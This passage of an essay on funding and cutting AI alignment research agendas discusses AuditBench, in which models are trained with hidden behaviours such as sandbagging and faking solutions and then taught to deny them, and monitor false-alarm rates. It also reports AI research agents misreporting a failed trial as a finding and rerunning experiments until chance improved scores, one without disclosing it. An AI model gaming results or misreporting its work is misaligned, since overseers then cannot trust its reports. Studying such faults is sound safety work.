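2. Judge present results and prospects separately. Results are a matter of what the method does today compared with the alternatives. For prospects, reviewers should name the obstacle and explain why more work would or would not remove it. Lighthill did this when he blamed the combinatorial explosion. In practice the two judgements run together, because an impressive demonstration makes people optimistic about everything else. Asking different people for each judgement reduces this.

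3. Name the one quantity whose change would reverse the verdict. For widely read translations in 1966, it was the extra time that readers needed. Suppose that an agenda aims to build a monitor for AI agents that take a million actions a day, and that staff can check 500 alarms. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions raises 10,000 alarms. The false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.05 percent before anyone can use the monitor, and reviewers can argue about whether it will. The danger is choosing a quantity because it is easy to measure. Some theories have no such number, and then the funder should name an event, such as a theorem that correctly predicts something new about a real network.

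4. Mix the reviewers. An agency needs people who know the method, people who favour a rival method, and outsiders who can check the arithmetic and the claims about use. Specialists alone can be too harsh or too generous, and single reviews are unreliable, so several people should score the agenda independently before they talk. In a field as small as alignment, the same people advise, apply and compete, and many work for AI companies. AISI invites researchers from many disciplines to apply, and some of them could also serve as reviewers.

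5. Agree on a test and a simple baseline before paying. The researchers should accept in writing that a certain result would count against them. The baseline matters as much as the test: Google DeepMind's team learned little about sparse autoencoders' usefulness until it compared them with a linear probe. Once money depends on a test, people will optimise for it, so the funder should use several tests and keep at least one hidden.

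6. Set a date for review and a trigger that brings it forward. Without a date, a grant continues because nobody has a reason to look at it. A trigger might be a cheaper method that overtakes the agenda or a new kind of model to which it doesn't apply. Researchers will often ask for one more year when the date comes, and they may be right, since the European Commission needed more than a decade to get general use out of Systran. The funder can decide at the start what result would justify an extension, and allow only one.

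7. If cutting, say what must be kept. Tests, data and code can serve whichever approach comes next, and a few trained people can restart a subject much faster than newcomers. ALPAC's advice on what to keep came to little because no agency had to find the money. A funder can avoid this by reserving part of the original budget, perhaps a tenth, for winding the work down.

The fifth step is the hardest in alignment, because a fair test needs a case in which someone already knows the right answer.

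### Tests with a known answer

One solution is to train a model to misbehave on certain inputs and then see whether a method can catch or repair the fault. In its guide for applicants, Open Philanthropy compares this to a challenge trial, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. It asks for attackers who have full control of the model's internal numbers, and for faults that survive ordinary safety training. These conditions make it harder for a defence to pass by handling only easy cases.

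For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models of this kind from Meta's Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model slightly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another faked solutions to impossible programming problems. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models revealed their hidden behaviours too readily when asked, so the team trained them not to, using a milder method for half of each group and a stronger one for the rest.

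An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each model without knowing what was hidden. It could always chat with the model, and in most versions of the experiment it also had one extra tool. It finished by listing ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The team ran every combination of tool and model sixteen times. The table shows some of the results.

| Investigator's tools | Hidden behaviour found |
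|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that makes the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that makes the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that supplies the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of ready-made test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a copy of the model whose activations researchers have pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

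Two of these tools made the investigator worse. Models pushed towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall. In one group of runs they raised the success rate from one in sixteen to eight in sixteen, but three other tools reached fourteen or fifteen on the same model. A funder who saw only the comparison with chat would have been impressed by sparse autoencoders.

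The choice of models mattered even more. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 percent. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built on a single kind of training could create false confidence. A grant condition should therefore require success on the hardest models, which someone other than the grantee should build.

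Humans can also play the investigator, as in Anthropic's 2025 exercise, but the same people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer. In another game that year, Jordan Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify which models were doing this.

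These tests probably make detection look easier than it will be. The trainers introduced each fault through deliberate, narrow training, which can leave clear traces in a small part of the model. A fault that developed by accident during ordinary training might be spread more widely. AuditBench also gives the investigator ten guesses and doesn't penalise wrong ones, so it would not expose a method that flags every model as faulty. Adding some models without planted faults would fix that.

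Known-answer tests suit agendas that try to find or remove faults. They are of little use for judging a mathematical theory like MIRI's, or a method meant for systems that can hide things much better than Llama can. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a detection method, since a method that cannot find a planted fault is unlikely to find a subtler one. Passing is weaker evidence in the method's favor, but enough to justify a larger grant.

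### An invented example of staged funding

In this invented example, a funder has ten agendas and knows that one would produce a useful method if fully funded, but not which one. Each agenda needs £1 million for a first stage and £5 million for a follow-on, so funding all ten completely costs £60 million and produces one useful method.

Under staged funding, each of the ten agendas gets £1 million and then takes a test. If the test passes 70 percent of sound agendas and 20 percent of unsound ones, an average of 0.7 sound agendas and 1.8 of the nine unsound ones reach the second stage. The funder spends £10 million on first stages and £12.5 million on follow-ons (2.5 agendas at £5 million each), for a total of £22.5 million. Dividing by 0.7 gives about £32 million for each sound agenda that gets full funding.

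Now suppose the test is whether the method is useful today. Only 30 percent of sound but immature agendas pass, while 20 percent of unsound ones still do. IBM's statistical translation might have failed such a test in 1990.

| Policy | Spending | Chance of fully funding the sound agenda | Cost per sound agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund all ten completely | £60 million | 100% | £60 million |
| Test that passes 70% of sound and 20% of unsound agendas | £22.5 million | 70% | £32 million |
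| Test of present usefulness, passing 30% and 20% | £20.5 million | 30% | £68 million |

Testing agendas for present usefulness is worse than using no test, even though sound agendas are still more likely to pass than unsound ones. With the other numbers unchanged, a test is worth using only if at least 35 percent of sound agendas pass it. A funder who has a weak test and cannot improve it would do better to award full grants by lottery, which costs £60 million per sound agenda whatever the size of the budget.

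Cost per sound agenda is the right measure when good proposals are plentiful and money is scarce. If these ten agendas are the only ones anybody has, the extra cost of not missing the sound one matters more. Funding all ten instead of relying on the good test costs another £37.5 million and raises the chance of backing the sound agenda by 30 percentage points, or £125 million per extra sound agenda funded. That is too much for most research, but perhaps not for a method that would make powerful AI safe.

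A second trial for the failed agendas is cheaper. Suppose the funder gives each of them another £1 million for a trial that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. This costs £15.75 million, including the extra follow-ons, and saves the sound agenda 21 percent of the time, so each extra sound agenda costs £75 million. Different people should design the second trial, because the money is wasted if it repeats the first one's mistakes.

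Nobody knows the real pass rates or how many alignment agendas are sound. A funder could start to estimate the pass rates by continuing to fund a few randomly chosen agendas that failed and later comparing them with those that passed.

### The case for harsher cuts

The argument so far has mostly favoured patience, but there are good reasons to be stricter in alignment than in machine translation. One is the shortage of people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. If an unpromising agenda occupies ten of the field's best people, the loss of their time matters more than the grant money. However, ending a grant does not ensure that researchers move to more promising work. Many of those who lost AI jobs at Edinburgh went abroad, and a theorist who loses an alignment grant may not take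 up somebody else's experiments. Offering people a year's salary to change direction would solve much of this problem, and it costs far less than continuing the agenda.

Weak methods can also give false reassurance. Readers could see when a translation program was bad, and it mainly wasted their time, but a bad method for detecting a model's hidden aims may lead a company to release a model that it should have kept back. Bowkis and colleagues add that several weak results can be weaker evidence than they seem when they share an assumption. For example, if ten tests have the same blind spot, passing all of them is hardly better evidence than passing one.

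This is a strong argument against relying on a weak method when deciding whether to release a model, but a much weaker argument against studying the method. A funder can write this distinction into the grant, for example by requiring the researchers to publish the method's failure rate on planted faults wherever they recommend using it.

Some subjects also keep going after they stop being promising. Supporters train students, the students become reviewers, and the subject looks healthy because so many people work on it. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, despite the lack of evidence. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may never get such a clear experiment, so they need scheduled reviews as a partial substitute.

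A funder can resume work it has stopped, as ARPA did with speech recognition. How readily a funder should stop an agenda depends largely on who else would fund it. If a small foundation drops a sound agenda, a larger one may pick it up. Few other funders could replace Coefficient Giving's support if it dropped a sound agenda, so it should require stronger evidence before stopping one, and should stop agendas one at a time instead of a whole area at once.

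### AI agents and the price of a first trial

First trials cost £1 million in the example because people do the work. AI agents can already do some of it for much less if the task has a clear score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on how well a weak model can train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. Two researchers spent seven days on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for another five days and closed 97 percent of the gap, for about $18,000.

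The result carried over only partly to other settings. On two kinds of task the agents had not worked on, their best method recovered 94 percent of the gap for mathematics and 47 percent for programming. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training. Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

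Newer agents did well on a wider set of problems. In one study, agents looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in small models, such as deception and flattery (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For seven of the faults, the study also collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

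Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts. Another version of the paper has the more accurate title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The agents need existing benchmarks, which an early-stage agenda often lacks.

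Agents do much worse when they have to decide for themselves what is worth trying. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the Epoch AI test that newer models overtook. The test gave agents 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the paper's gain. A Princeton team had an AI system attempt the questions from two computer science papers, spending up to six days and $3,000 of computing on each. The researchers who wrote the papers scored its attempts 2 and 1 out of 6, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* report. The system ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing unused.

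Agents can also misread a failed trial. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. Astra reported this as a finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still did not meet the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

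The most important result for a funder is that no agent matched the original paper's score, even with help. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 the paper's text, and also tested newer models that had probably seen it in training. Agents that cannot reproduce a method known to work will often fail with a sound new one, so their failure is poor evidence against an agenda.

The agents' successes need checking too. In Epoch's test, two models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and one of them did not mention this in its write-up. Chen and colleagues found this and other kinds of cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts. Their safeguards are worth copying. Each agent had to describe its method in full before it saw any result, a second AI system compared the description with the code, and the operating system blocked the agents from accessing one benchmark.

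Agents also tend to follow the existing literature. When they worked on flattery, 98 percent of their methods were versions of one published approach. They might therefore test an unusual agenda poorly unless its own researchers supervise them. People working with agents are more promising. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task, making a training program run faster, again had a clear score.

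In the invented example, suppose the funder replaces the £1 million stage with an agent trial that costs £50,000 per agenda, including the people who check it. If the agent trial passes only half of sound agendas and 30 percent of unsound ones, each sound agenda costs £33 million, slightly more than with the human trial. The funder saves nothing, even though the trial costs a twentieth as much, because the follow-on grants cost far more than the trials.

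Agents work better as a lenient filter before the human stage. If they pass 90 percent of sound agendas and 60 percent of unsound ones, and the agendas that pass then go through the £1 million stage and its test, the cost falls to about £24 million, but the chance of keeping the sound agenda falls from 70 to 63 percent.
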